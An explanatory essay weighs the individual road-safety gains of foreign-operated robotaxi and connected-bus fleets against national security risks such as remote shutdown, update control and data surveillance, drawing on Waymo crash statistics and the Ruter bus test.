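# When one AI system serves the whole world: gains for individual security and risks to national security

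## What individual and national security mean when one AI system works everywhere

A globally operated AI system has copies working in many countries that share the same software and the same operator. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system and can change it. Such a system can make people safer wherever it works, but it can also give its operator, and the government whose laws bind that operator, power over the countries that come to rely on it. Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, are an early case. Suppose a foreign company offers a country a large fleet of them, and the country has to decide whether to let the fleet in. The cars crash less often than human drivers, so fewer people would die or end up in hospital. But the company's engineers can stop every car from abroad. Their government could order them to do so, and a hacker who got hold of their tools could do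 the same.

Denmark is close to facing this choice. The Chinese company WeRide and the Danish car-sharing firm GreenMobility aim to open a public robotaxi service there in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve, according to *Chinese autonomous taxi technology enters European markets* (2026), a report from the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online. Denmark would be WeRide's sixth European market. *Førerløse biler med teknologi fra Kina på vej til København* (Sjöberg, 2026), an article in the Danish newspaper Berlingske, describes a ride in a driverless bus that astonished both the newspaper and a government minister, though worries about spying and road safety remained. The European Union wants robotaxis to arrive sooner, according to Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026).

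The home state is the state whose law binds the operator (China, for WeRide), and the host state is the state where the system works and whose people rely on it. Each ride is a local task because it directly affects only the passenger and the traffic around the car. "Security" can mean the passenger's or the host state's, and the fleet may improve one while harming the other.

### Security for people and security for states

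In its 1994 Human Development Report, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) argued that governments had thought too much about defending territory and too little about the people who live on it. It called its alternative "human security". The *Human Development Report 2014* (2014) repeats the original definition of human security as "safety from the constant threats of hunger, disease, crime and repression" and protection from "sudden and hurtful disruptions in the patterns of our daily lives".

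The UNDP sorted the threats under seven headings: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security. It put traffic accidents under personal security, along with crime and war. It noted that they were the leading cause of death for people aged 15 to 30 in industrial countries. In South Africa in 1993, traffic accidents killed 10,000 people, three times as many as political violence did. Taxi safety is therefore a security issue in the UNDP's sense.

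Critics found the idea of human security too broad to use. In *The Evolution of International Security Studies* (2009), Buzan and Hansen quote the political scientist Roland Paris: "if human security means almost anything, then it effectively means nothing". Some researchers responded by narrowing it. The Human Security Report, a survey of violence around the world, counts only violent threats to individuals, partly because a concept that covers both genocide and affronts to dignity is of little help in analyzing policy. Neither version fits a robotaxi fleet well. The narrow one leaves out car crashes, which the fleet is meant to prevent, and the broad one covers too much to add up. A workable definition between the two is that individual security means a person's protection from death, injury, crime, abuse and loss of essential services, most of which can be counted.

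National security is harder to define. The best-known attempt to do so is a book by Barry Buzan, a scholar of international relations, first published in 1983. In *People, States & Fear*, a Spanish translation of the book's introduction and final chapter, Buzan (2008) lists more than a dozen definitions by other writers and accepts none of them as complete. Giacomo Luciani defines national security as the ability to resist foreign aggression. Richard Ullman takes a wider view, defining a threat to national security as an action or series of actions that could sharply lower the quality of life of a state's inhabitants within a short time, or significantly narrow the choices open to its government or to private groups within it.

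Ullman's definition suits the fleet better than Luciani's. Someone could stop a country's taxis without invading it, and the country's choices can begin to narrow before that happens. Buzan similarly treats security as freedom from threat. *Re-thinking (in)security discourses from a critical perspective* (2015) quotes him as saying that for states and societies this means the ability to keep their "independent identity" and "functional integrity". In terms a ministry could apply, national security is a state's ability to protect its territory, institutions and essential services and to make decisions without coercion.

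Buzan also warns that because "national security" is a vague and powerful term, politicians can use it to justify policies they would otherwise have to explain. His examples include closer political surveillance and economic protectionism. The warning matters for any decision about foreign technology. When a government turns the fleet away "for national security," that phrase alone does not show whether the government is worried about a remote shutdown or is protecting a domestic carmaker.

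### Why the two can come apart

Buzan argues that national security is not simply the sum of individual security across the population. People depend on their state for protection, but the state can also threaten them, or expose them to harm when its dealings with other states go badly. Buzan regards this tension as permanent because states and the system of states have features that can't be reduced to those of individuals. Individuals and groups can also endanger the state.

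With the robotaxis, the host state protects passengers when it tests the cars, investigates crashes and punishes an operator that hides defects. It threatens them if it demands the record of every journey and uses it to find out who visited an opposition politician. If the host state quarrels with the home state over trade or a border, and the home state has the fleet switched off, a patient on her way to dialysis may be stranded because of a dispute she had no part in.

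As Buzan and Hansen explain, Buzan held that no general formula can settle the relation between individual and collective security in advance, and that researchers have to work out how the two relate and then look at how they conflict in actual cases. For a globally operated AI system, that means looking first at how it is built.

### How one system works in many places

The operator trains one driving model, a large neural network, on records of real driving and on simulated traffic. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters, which the operator copies to the computer in every car. Each car runs the model on board to turn signals from its cameras and other sensors into steering and braking, because a mobile connection is too slow and patchy for decisions that must be made within a fraction of a second. So far, this is much like exporting any other machine.

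The rest of the system needs a connection. Cloud servers in the operator's data centers match passengers with cars, supply maps and track the condition of the fleet. They can also command a car to pull over. When a car meets a situation its software cannot resolve, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, a remote worker looks through its cameras and decides how it should proceed. That worker may be in another country. The cars also send back data, such as recordings of near misses, which the operator uses to train the next version of the model. The operator then sends the new version to the cars through the network as an over-the-air update, without a visit to a garage.

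This loop is a good part of why one large system can be safer than many small ones. A near miss on an icy road in one country can improve the driving in another a few weeks later, but the loop also spreads mistakes.

Other globally operated systems do less of their processing locally. A model that searches programs for security flaws often runs entirely in the operator's data centers, so a customer who loses the connection loses the service at once. In an earthquake warning system built on phones, the phones report shaking, and a distant server determines whether to send an alert.

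### How a local task gets national effects

Human taxi drivers also fail, but they fail separately. Suppose each of 10,000 robotaxis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on a given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten cars stop each day and hardly anyone notices. If the breakdowns instead come from something the cars share, such as a bad update, the average is the same, but all 10,000 cars stop on one day in a thousand, some of them in front of ambulances, and none stop on the other days. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a mass stop of robotaxis has already happened in Wuhan.

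Data add up in a similar way. One trip reveals little, but a year of trips across a whole city can show where officials live, which office buildings are busy at night and when soldiers return to a base. The operator may therefore hold state secrets that no single passenger gave away.

Dependence builds up more slowly. In the first year, a city that loses its robotaxis goes back to its old taxis. After ten years, many drivers have found other work and some families have sold their cars, so the same loss does far more damage. The possibility of withdrawal, meaning that the operator or its government ends the host state's access, then gives them leverage even if neither ever does so. A host government that softens its position in a trade dispute because it fears losing the robotaxis has already lost some of its ability to decide freely.

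All of this can apply even when more than one system serves the world, because being "single" is a matter of degree. If two fleets each carry half of a city's passengers and share nothing, the failure of one leaves the city with half its service, which is bad but perhaps bearable. If both rent servers from the same cloud company, one outage there can stop both. Three rival brands from the same home state are close to a single system where government orders are concerned. It is therefore more useful to count how many separate failures or orders it would take to stop most of the service than to count brands.

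The table sets out the combinations. Its examples are invented, and each compares a country that uses the system with the same country without it.

| | State safer | State less safe |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals safer | A flaw-finding system helps hospitals and power companies repair their software before criminals attack it | A foreign-run robotaxi fleet reduces road injuries, but its operator can stop it from abroad |
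| Individuals less safe | A government uses the fleet's journey records to catch foreign spies, and also to follow its critics | A faulty update makes the cars brake too late and blocks roads that emergency services need |

A system can move from one cell to another while doing its task equally well. A fleet of fifty cars doesn't endanger a state, whoever controls it, but a fleet of fifty thousand might. The flaw-finding system leaves the top left cell if its operator tells the home state's intelligence service about the flaws before the hospitals have fixed them.

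### Whose security comes first

Most of the argument is about the top right cell, where people gain security and the state loses it. How much the state's loss should count depends partly on what states are for, which people have long disputed.

Those who put the state first usually start from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. He argued that without a common authority, people live in constant fear of one another, because even the strongest are defenseless when they sleep. So they accept a sovereign in return for protection. Buzan's more modern reason is that, without a world government, states are the highest authority and the framework within which order exists. Applied to the fleet, the argument is that the passenger's safety depends on courts, police, hospitals and road inspectors, which all depend on a state that can act. If a foreign power can coerce that state, everyone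 is more exposed, including people who never take a taxi.

Their opponents value the state only for the protection it gives people, and they point out that some states are too weak to protect anyone while others endanger their own people. According to the Human Security Report, governments killed far more of their own people over the past hundred years than foreign armies did. *Promoting Security*, a chapter of the Commission on Global Governance's *Our Global Neighbourhood* (1995), accepts that defense against aggression remains essential, but adds that the idea of state sovereignty has encouraged severe restrictions on citizens' rights. The scholar Ken Booth went further and argued that individual humans are the ultimate object of security, because states do not reliably provide it.

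According to Buzan and Hansen, Hobbesians concede that most states are far from ideal but reply that having none would be much worse. Buzan and Hansen observe that the two sides tend to talk past each other, one citing evidence about real states and the other using a thought experiment about life without any. They also report a better objection to Booth, which is that individuals still need some collective body to protect them, so anyone who removes the state from its central role has to say what would do its job.

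The Hobbesian comparison is too extreme for a decision about robotaxis, though, because the country will still have a government after the fleet arrives. The country may lose some freedom of action, and the state-first side has to show how much protection would be lost as a result. The people-first side cannot ignore that loss either, because a weakened state protects people less well. Up to this point, both sides need the same estimates.

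The two views lead to different judgments in two situations. In the first, the host government gives in to a foreign demand and nobody is ever hurt as a result. Someone who values the state's independence for itself counts that as a loss, while someone who values the state only as protection does so only if people eventually lose something, which could include their say in how their country is run. In the second, the foreign operator refuses to give a repressive host state the records of its passengers' journeys. On the state-first view, the country has lost control of something on its own territory, but on the people-first view, the refusal may be one of the best reasons to let the fleet in.

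## Finding out who can command, change and watch the system

Before a government can judge the fleet, it has to know who could stop it. The brand on the cars is a poor guide, because several firms usually run a robotaxi service together, and the one the passenger pays may be unable to change any of the software. The government can find out by listing the control points, meaning every place from which someone can command, update, observe or switch off the system, and identifying who controls each one.

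### Drawing the map

It helps to identify the functions first, then ask which company performs each one. Six questions cover most of a fleet. For each question, the table lists the evidence that would answer it and how a contract or a familiar brand can mislead.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | What a contract or brand can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the driving model? | Cut the link to the operator and see how long local staff can run and repair the cars | The local partner has files it cannot decrypt, or a license that expires |
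| Who signs updates? | Try to install an update that lacks the operator's signature, then one that lacks the local partner's | The partner's right of approval exists only on paper |
| Who can send commands? | A full list of commands and accounts, checked against recorded traffic and tried on a real car | The remote staff work for a contractor in a third country |
| Who receives the data? | Recorded traffic, plus the servers' own logs of who has read what | The server is local, but engineers abroad can log in |
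| Who owns the machines? | Registrations, leases and loan agreements | The owner can park the cars but cannot run them alone |
| Whose law binds these people? | Company registers, places of work, statutes and court practice | A local subsidiary has a foreign parent, and an order to it may be secret |

Before a car installs new software, it checks for a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it rejects software without one. Whoever holds the key can therefore change anything the software controls, including the list of people allowed to send commands. For example, an operator that truthfully says it has no stop button today could add one in next week's update. This makes the key more important than most of the other control points.

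Data are harder to trace than commands. An inspector who records a car's network traffic may learn that it sent two gigabytes to a server in Frankfurt overnight, but the traffic is encrypted, so the inspector can't tell whether it contained engine temperatures or pictures of a barracks. Finding out requires the decryption keys or access to the server. The map of control points also goes out of date when a new modem or cloud supplier adds one, and someone has to check again.

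### The bus inside the mountain

Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding Akershus region, did part of this work in the summer of 2025. Newsday reports that the company says it runs half of Norway's public transport. Its buses have human drivers and no driving model, but some have the same kind of connection to their maker as a robotaxi does.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* is the company's own account of a test of two buses inside a mountain. One was a brand-new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter wanted to know whether anyone could spy through the buses or interfere with them remotely. According to Fortune (2025), the underground site blocked external signals, which makes it easier to see what a bus itself sends and receives.

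The results were reassuring about spying, since the cameras had no connection to the internet, but less so about interference. Yutong had direct digital access to each bus for updates and diagnostics, and could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The Dutch bus could not receive over-the-air updates. Experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform whose customers included Yutong, and the platform's provider has since fixed them. A buyer could easily miss a control point like this platform, because the buyer has no contract with the company that runs it.

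The testers found a route to the power system, but nobody used it to stop a bus remotely from China during the test, and ScandAsia reports that the testers found no sign of anyone having misused it. The test also did not show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones. The German trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, in *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, asked why Ruter had compared the Yutong with an old bus that had no such connection, when it could have used a modern European one. The criticism is fair, because the finding is about connected buses, and a new European model might have produced much the same result. Ruter's chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, told the newspaper Aftenposten that the results were "not as bad as I had feared".

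Yutong rejected Ruter's finding in two different ways. According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025), the company said that controlling or deactivating its buses from China was technically impossible. In routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025), it said only that its European buses don't support remote control of acceleration, steering or braking. The first statement contradicts Ruter's finding, but the second is compatible with it, because a bus that loses power stops without anyone touching its brakes. A trial in which someone with the maker's credentials tries to shut down a parked bus would resolve the disagreement.

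Yutong also said that it installs an upgrade only after the customer has agreed to it. This gives the customer real control only if the bus itself rejects software that the customer hasn't approved. If asking is just a step in Yutong's procedure, Yutong could skip it. The company also has certificates under two United Nations regulations, on vehicle cybersecurity and on software updates. These are evidence that a manufacturer manages its updates and guards against intruders, but they don't show what it could do under orders.

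The same bus model can have a different map in another country. Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, says that since a change of procedure in 2025 its staff install updates only in person, with the bus operator's written permission. The British transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, relied on this arrangement to reassure Parliament in the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). She counted just over 600 Yutong buses in England, about 2 percent of the total. But Pelican also told worried customers that they could unplug the SIM card, so the connection is apparently still there. An inspector would want to know whether someone in China could still send an update over it.

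Ruter reported that the bus had only one route to its critical functions, which made it easy to isolate. It said it was building firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that it could examine the maker's updates before they reached the bus. It also promised stricter requirements for future purchases.

A year later, two Norwegian specialists were less confident. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, point out that nobody demonstrated removing the SIM card during the test, and that the testers only suggested isolating the communication module that contains it. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals could also provide access, and a maker could hide an electronic SIM on a chip. They add that the maker encrypts the updates and controls the whole process, which suggests that delaying an update may give Ruter more time but not let it inspect the contents. Tjomsland works with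 the Lion Cage project, which shares its name with the test, and he and Breivik expected further trials in the autumn of 2026.

By then the question concerned more than one company. Of Ruter's 1,401 buses, 305 came from China, according to Tu.no's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. By 2033, around 60 percent of all Norwegian buses could come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation if no countermeasures are taken, according to Solberg (2026) in *Regjeringen vurderer maksgrense for kinesiske busser*. In August 2026 the government proposed security guidance for public buyers and an exemption from the zero-emission rule where security requires it, with comments due by November 19.

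### Who runs the robotaxis in Zagreb and London

Zagreb has had paid robotaxi rides since April 2026, with a trained operator on board. On September 10, the Croatian company Verne and the Chinese company Pony.ai began carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel, on a 22-kilometer route between Verne's headquarters and the airport. Accounts differ on who can ride. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, reports that passengers book through Uber. Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* describes the driverless rides as non-commercial tests that are unavailable in either the Verne or the Uber app. The second account is more likely to be right, since Alvarez (2026), in *First driverless robotaxi in Europe*, also describes invited passengers.

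Customers of the paid service see a Croatian brand or an American app, but more companies are involved. Verne owns the fleet, according to The Next Web (2026), and its remote team monitors the cars, which the Chinese carmaker BAIC builds. Sia (2026) explains in *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb* that Pony.ai supplies the complete driving technology, while the onboard computer is based on a platform from the American chip company Nvidia and runs Nvidia's operating system.

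So the machines and the people watching them are under Croatian control, and the model is under Chinese control. Pony.ai probably holds the signing key too, though this is an inference from the fact that a company supplying the whole driving system normally has to be able to repair it. Pony.ai's launch announcement, *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026), assigns "local operations" to partners such as Verne but doesn't cover who approves updates, where the recordings go or whether Pony.ai's engineers can send commands of their own. Croatian regulators could find out how much Verne depends on Pony.ai by cutting the link between them for a week and seeing whether Verne can keep the cars on the road.

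In London, the ride-hailing brand would be even further removed from the company that supplies the driving system. In December 2025 the American ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft announced separate plans to test cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, in the city during 2026, subject to approval. Ministers laid the regulations for a permit scheme for self-driving passenger services before Parliament only in the spring of 2026, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads, Department for Transport* (2026). A later letter to the committee states that they expect the full framework for self-driving vehicles by late 2027.

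The two apps compete, but a faulty update from Baidu, or an order to Baidu to stop, would cost both of them their Apollo Go cars at once. The permit application would be a natural moment to ask Baidu, Uber and Lyft the six questions separately, since each knows only part of the answer. (Switzerland's public bus company PostAuto has made its own arrangement with Apollo Go.)

A domestic operator can also have control points abroad. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, the chief safety officer of Waymo, the American robotaxi company, acknowledged that some of the staff who assist its cars remotely work in the Philippines. Waymo said these workers give guidance when a car requests it and never drive the car. Senator Ed Markey objected to people overseas influencing vehicles on American roads.

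Waymo's distinction between answering a car's questions and driving it matters, because a worker who can only answer questions has much less power than one who can steer, but it still needs testing. An inspector could have a remote worker give a car bad advice, such as telling it to enter a closed lane, and see whether the car rejects it. The inspector could also withhold all answers and count how many cars get stuck. Even a worker who can't control the driving may see through the cameras, and a criminal who bribes that worker may see the same pictures. When the worker is in the Philippines, protecting an American street therefore depends partly on Philippine law and the security of the office there.

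### Why the center of a network gives power

The 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why such arrangements matter to states. New members of a global network tend to connect where most others already are, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

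Their main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based service through which banks send each other payment messages. Governments have used it for surveillance and sanctions, although it was designed for neither. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to be paid for its oil.

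A robotaxi network has a hub from the first day. Cars in Zagreb and Shenzhen do not need to communicate with each other, but both depend on Pony.ai. The company says it can change its mix of partners from one market to the next, so the local brand may differ in every city while Pony.ai remains the hub. It aims to have more than 3,500 robotaxis in over 20 cities by the end of 2026.

The comparison with SWIFT also has limits. Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs legal authority over the hub and institutions able to exploit it, so a company's nationality alone does not give its home state this power. A chokepoint also works only against users who have no good alternative. Iran's banks had no good substitute for SWIFT, whereas losing the roughly ten robotaxis that Zagreb had at launch would barely affect the city. Even a small fleet could be used for surveillance, however, because its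 cars can pass a military base every afternoon.

### What a fleet can see

The historian Chris Miller testified to a US commission in April 2026 that modern cars have dozens of sensors that collect data about the car and its surroundings, which he described as a major change from earlier cars. A robotaxi needs cameras on all sides to drive, and usually also has laser scanners, radar and satellite positioning. Cameras and microphones in the cabin help staff deal with a passenger who falls ill or leaves a bag behind. According to Breivik and Tjomsland, a connected vehicle might send home its position and the state of its systems, but potentially also video, sound, the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks and the identification numbers of phones.

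Uploading every picture from every camera would be slow and expensive, so an operator typically chooses which pictures the cars should save for upload. An engineer whose model handles tanker trucks badly can request more pictures of them from the fleet. The same tool could collect pictures of military trucks, or of everyone who enters one building. The map should therefore include the people who can write such requests. A record of past requests is probably better evidence of whether the cars have been used to spy than the operator's privacy policy.

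Chinese companies tested self-driving cars in the United States for years, and Fortune (2024) found that officials had no additional rules for overseeing them. "There's no one in charge," said Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a conservative-leaning think tank. This lack of oversight left an opportunity to spy, but it doesn't establish that anyone did.

China itself takes the danger seriously. In 2021, news organizations reported that it had restricted the use of Teslas by military personnel and staff of sensitive state companies because of what the cars' cameras might record. In 2022 the district of Beidaihe, where the country's leaders hold a summer retreat, barred Teslas for about two months. Some restrictions eased in 2024, after a Chinese industry body found that Tesla's locally built cars met data-security requirements. *Smartphones on wheels*, a report from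 the Polish research institute OSW, finds that Chinese state bodies increasingly describe connected cars as a national security risk, partly because the cars can collect data on military facilities and critical infrastructure.

The British armed forces have taken similar precautions against Chinese technology. The i Paper reported in April 2025 that staff at RAF Wyton, an air force base that houses military intelligence, had to park electric cars with Chinese components at least two miles away. The rule is a minor inconvenience, so officials needn't have thought the risk was large to impose it. It stops the cars' cameras from photographing the gate, but a record of a car parking in the same distant lot every weekday morning may still help to identify who works at the base.

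The usual reason for treating Chinese operators differently is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. Lawyers for the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei have argued that the law doesn't require companies to plant back doors in their equipment, and the law's defenders cite Article 8, which says intelligence work must respect the rights of individuals and organizations. Critics reply that a Chinese company has no independent court where it could challenge a request, and that the duty of secrecy would prevent it from telling foreign customers about one.

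The critics have the better case on the question a host state has to answer. Their argument doesn't depend on the broadest reading of Article 7, because a government can use a company that cannot safely refuse it. Wherever Pony.ai, Baidu or Yutong can command, change or watch a system, the Chinese state could therefore do so through them. However, the law is not evidence that the state has ever asked these companies for anything, and because it concerns intelligence, it applies more directly to watching a fleet than to stopping one.

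An account of who can watch the system should include other governments too. Yutong says it keeps its European data at an Amazon data center in Frankfurt, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. The server is therefore under German and EU law. But Amazon is an American company, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that such a company controls, wherever it is stored. Yutong, in turn, is subject to the Chinese government. Encryption may prevent Amazon from reading the data, but access then depends on who has the decryption key, which can't be determined from the server's location.

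### If most electronics already come from China

Many people find all this inconsistent. They argue that Beijing would hardly need a few thousand taxis to listen in or cause trouble, because Europeans already carry phones from Chinese factories and connect them to Chinese-made routers. Chinese carmakers also sold about 810,000 vehicles in Europe in 2025, by OSW's count. In the House of Lords in January 2026, a British minister called it "a fact of life" that all modern vehicles use software, according to the Westminster Brief transcript.

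Part of the answer is that making a device is different from controlling it. An iPhone may come from a factory in Zhengzhou, but Apple signs its updates in the United States. To misuse the phone, the factory would have had to hide something in it before it shipped, without Apple noticing. An operator with a live connection doesn't have to plan ahead, because it can change what the device does later. China's restrictions on Teslas support this distinction. Many of the restricted cars came from Tesla's factory in Shanghai, so China can't have been worried about where they were made.

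But the objection still has some force. A factory could add a hidden SIM like Breivik and Tjomsland's, and Chinese private cars often have live connections of their own. When asked why Norway was worrying about buses and not those cars, Breivik and Tjomsland replied that the same questions apply to both. Buses came first because they are a public service and part of the country's emergency plans, such as those for evacuations. The United States has gone further and restricted Chinese technology in connected cars generally.

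A host state should therefore ask how much the fleet adds to the power that foreign companies already have on its roads. If thousands of Chinese cars already drive past the naval base every day, ten robotaxis may add little to what Beijing could learn there. They add more to what a foreign company could do, because a robotaxi, unlike most private cars, has no one inside who can drive it home if it loses its connection.

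## Measuring what individuals gain and lose

A government that has mapped the control points knows who could stop the robotaxi fleet, but it also needs to know what its people would lose if it turned the fleet away. Suppose the fleet would drive *M* million miles a year. If human drivers on the same roads have *h* injury crashes per million miles and the robotaxis have *r*, the fleet would prevent *M* × (*h* − *r*) injury crashes a year. Most of the work is finding fair values for *h* and *r* and judging whether values from one country hold in another.

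Waymo is the best case to study, because it is the only American operator that regularly publishes how far its driverless cars travel.

### Building a fair comparison

Waymo's Safety Impact page concentrates on crashes that injure anyone, set off an airbag, or seriously injure or kill someone. It doesn't rely on deaths alone, though they matter most, because they are too rare to compare for a fleet of Waymo's size. Minor scrapes are common but hard to compare, because human drivers seldom report them, while American regulators long required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact. Waymo counts a crash regardless of who caused it or who was hurt. If a speeding driver hits a Waymo waiting at a red light and breaks his own wrist, Waymo counts that as an injury crash.

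The figure for human drivers, called the benchmark, comes from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo's analysts use the records for passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighborhoods where the robotaxis drive most. Downtown miles are usually more dangerous than suburban ones, so a county-wide average would make human drivers look too safe in the comparison. The analysts also raise the human injury rate because Americans don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. They make no such correction for serious injuries, so that benchmark is probably a little low.

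It is easy to use mismatched units when comparing crash rates. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A robotaxi that crashes every 100 miles is exactly as crash-prone as those drivers, but would look twice as bad if compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both robotaxis and human drivers. This method suits a small fleet among human drivers. If robotaxis replaced nearly every car in a country, it would count many prevented crashes twice, once for each car.

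### What Waymo's cars have done so far

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, published in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where a driver who misjudges a gap or runs a light can do great harm.

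Waymo has since updated the figures several times. Over more than 220 million miles through March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, and 82 percent fewer with any injury. That is 45 fewer serious crashes and 707 fewer injury crashes, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*. The latest figures, which cover 271.3 million miles through the end of June, show 95 percent fewer serious crashes (55 fewer) and again 82 percent fewer injury crashes (841 fewer).

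Rapid growth doesn't seem to have made Waymo's cars less safe. At the end of 2025, when its total was 170.7 million miles, Waymo reported an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes. The roughly 100 million miles added since then show about the same reduction on their own. Looking at them separately matters because running totals like these could hide a recent decline in safety.

The figure for all injuries is much more certain than the one for serious injuries. Waymo's rates imply that its cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Chance could easily move a count of 183 by a couple of dozen, so the reduction is somewhere between 79 and 85 percent. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

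The 95 percent reduction is based on only about three serious crashes, against an expected 58. A fleet that averages anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over the long run could plausibly have had three, so the plausible range for the reduction is roughly 85 to 99 percent. The figure also depends on classification, because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the figure to 91 percent.

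Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. At the average rate for human drivers in its first four cities, a fleet would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Robotaxis with half that rate would be in three on average, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Individual cases are also hard to interpret. In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company's own simulation of crashes that humans caused, and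 they can't reveal new kinds of crash that robotaxis might cause.

### An independent count

Waymo's staff chose the outcomes and built the benchmark, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried one out in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent of the crashes, including 64 in which a Waymo had no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 percent. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, almost exactly the reduction Waymo had reported.

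But the two percentages come from very different crash rates. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put human drivers at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts them at 3.77. The IIHS team did not correct for unreported crashes, and it averaged over whole urban areas, including quieter places where Waymo doesn't drive. It also counted fewer of Waymo's injury crashes, because it left out those too minor for most people to report. For a fleet that drives 50 million miles a year, Waymo's rates imply about 155 fewer injury crashes a year, and the IIHS rates about 60. A government that wants to weigh these injuries against a danger to the state needs the number of crashes avoided as well as the percentage.

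Both counts also depend on what operators tell the regulator. An operator that concealed an injury crash would risk punishment, but it writes its own description of the crash. For *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had an AI model read the descriptions that all American operators had filed. The recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text, apparently because it followed the operators' wording. The contact records still favor the robotaxis. In the more serious rear-end crashes, robotaxis were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front.

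Another complication is that many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so they have no occupants to injure. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 14 percent of those with an empty robotaxi, 44 percent of those with an occupied one and 66 percent of those with a human driver. Jang calculates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo responds that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its cars also had 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. This is good evidence that the cars drive more safely, but it doesn't show how large the reduction in injuries would be if every car were full.

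### Whether the gain would travel

Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar in all its cities, but the rate for human drivers varies more from city to city. The table uses Waymo's own figures through June 2026. The last column assumes 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, which is close to what Waymo's cars drive.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Reduction | Injury crashes prevented a year by 1,000 cars |
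|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% | about 300 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% | about 280 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% | about 135 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% | about 80 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% | about 70 |

The same fleet would prevent about four times as many injury crashes in San Francisco as in Phoenix, mainly because human drivers crash more often in San Francisco. A country with careful drivers and good roads therefore has less to gain. Road crashes kill less than a quarter as many people per head in Denmark as in the United States, partly because Danes drive less. If Danish drivers had one injury crash per million miles (an invented figure) and robotaxis kept to Waymo's average of 0.67, a thousand cars would prevent about 16 injury crashes a year. The government would have to measure the real Danish rate before it could estimate how many crashes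 the fleet would prevent.

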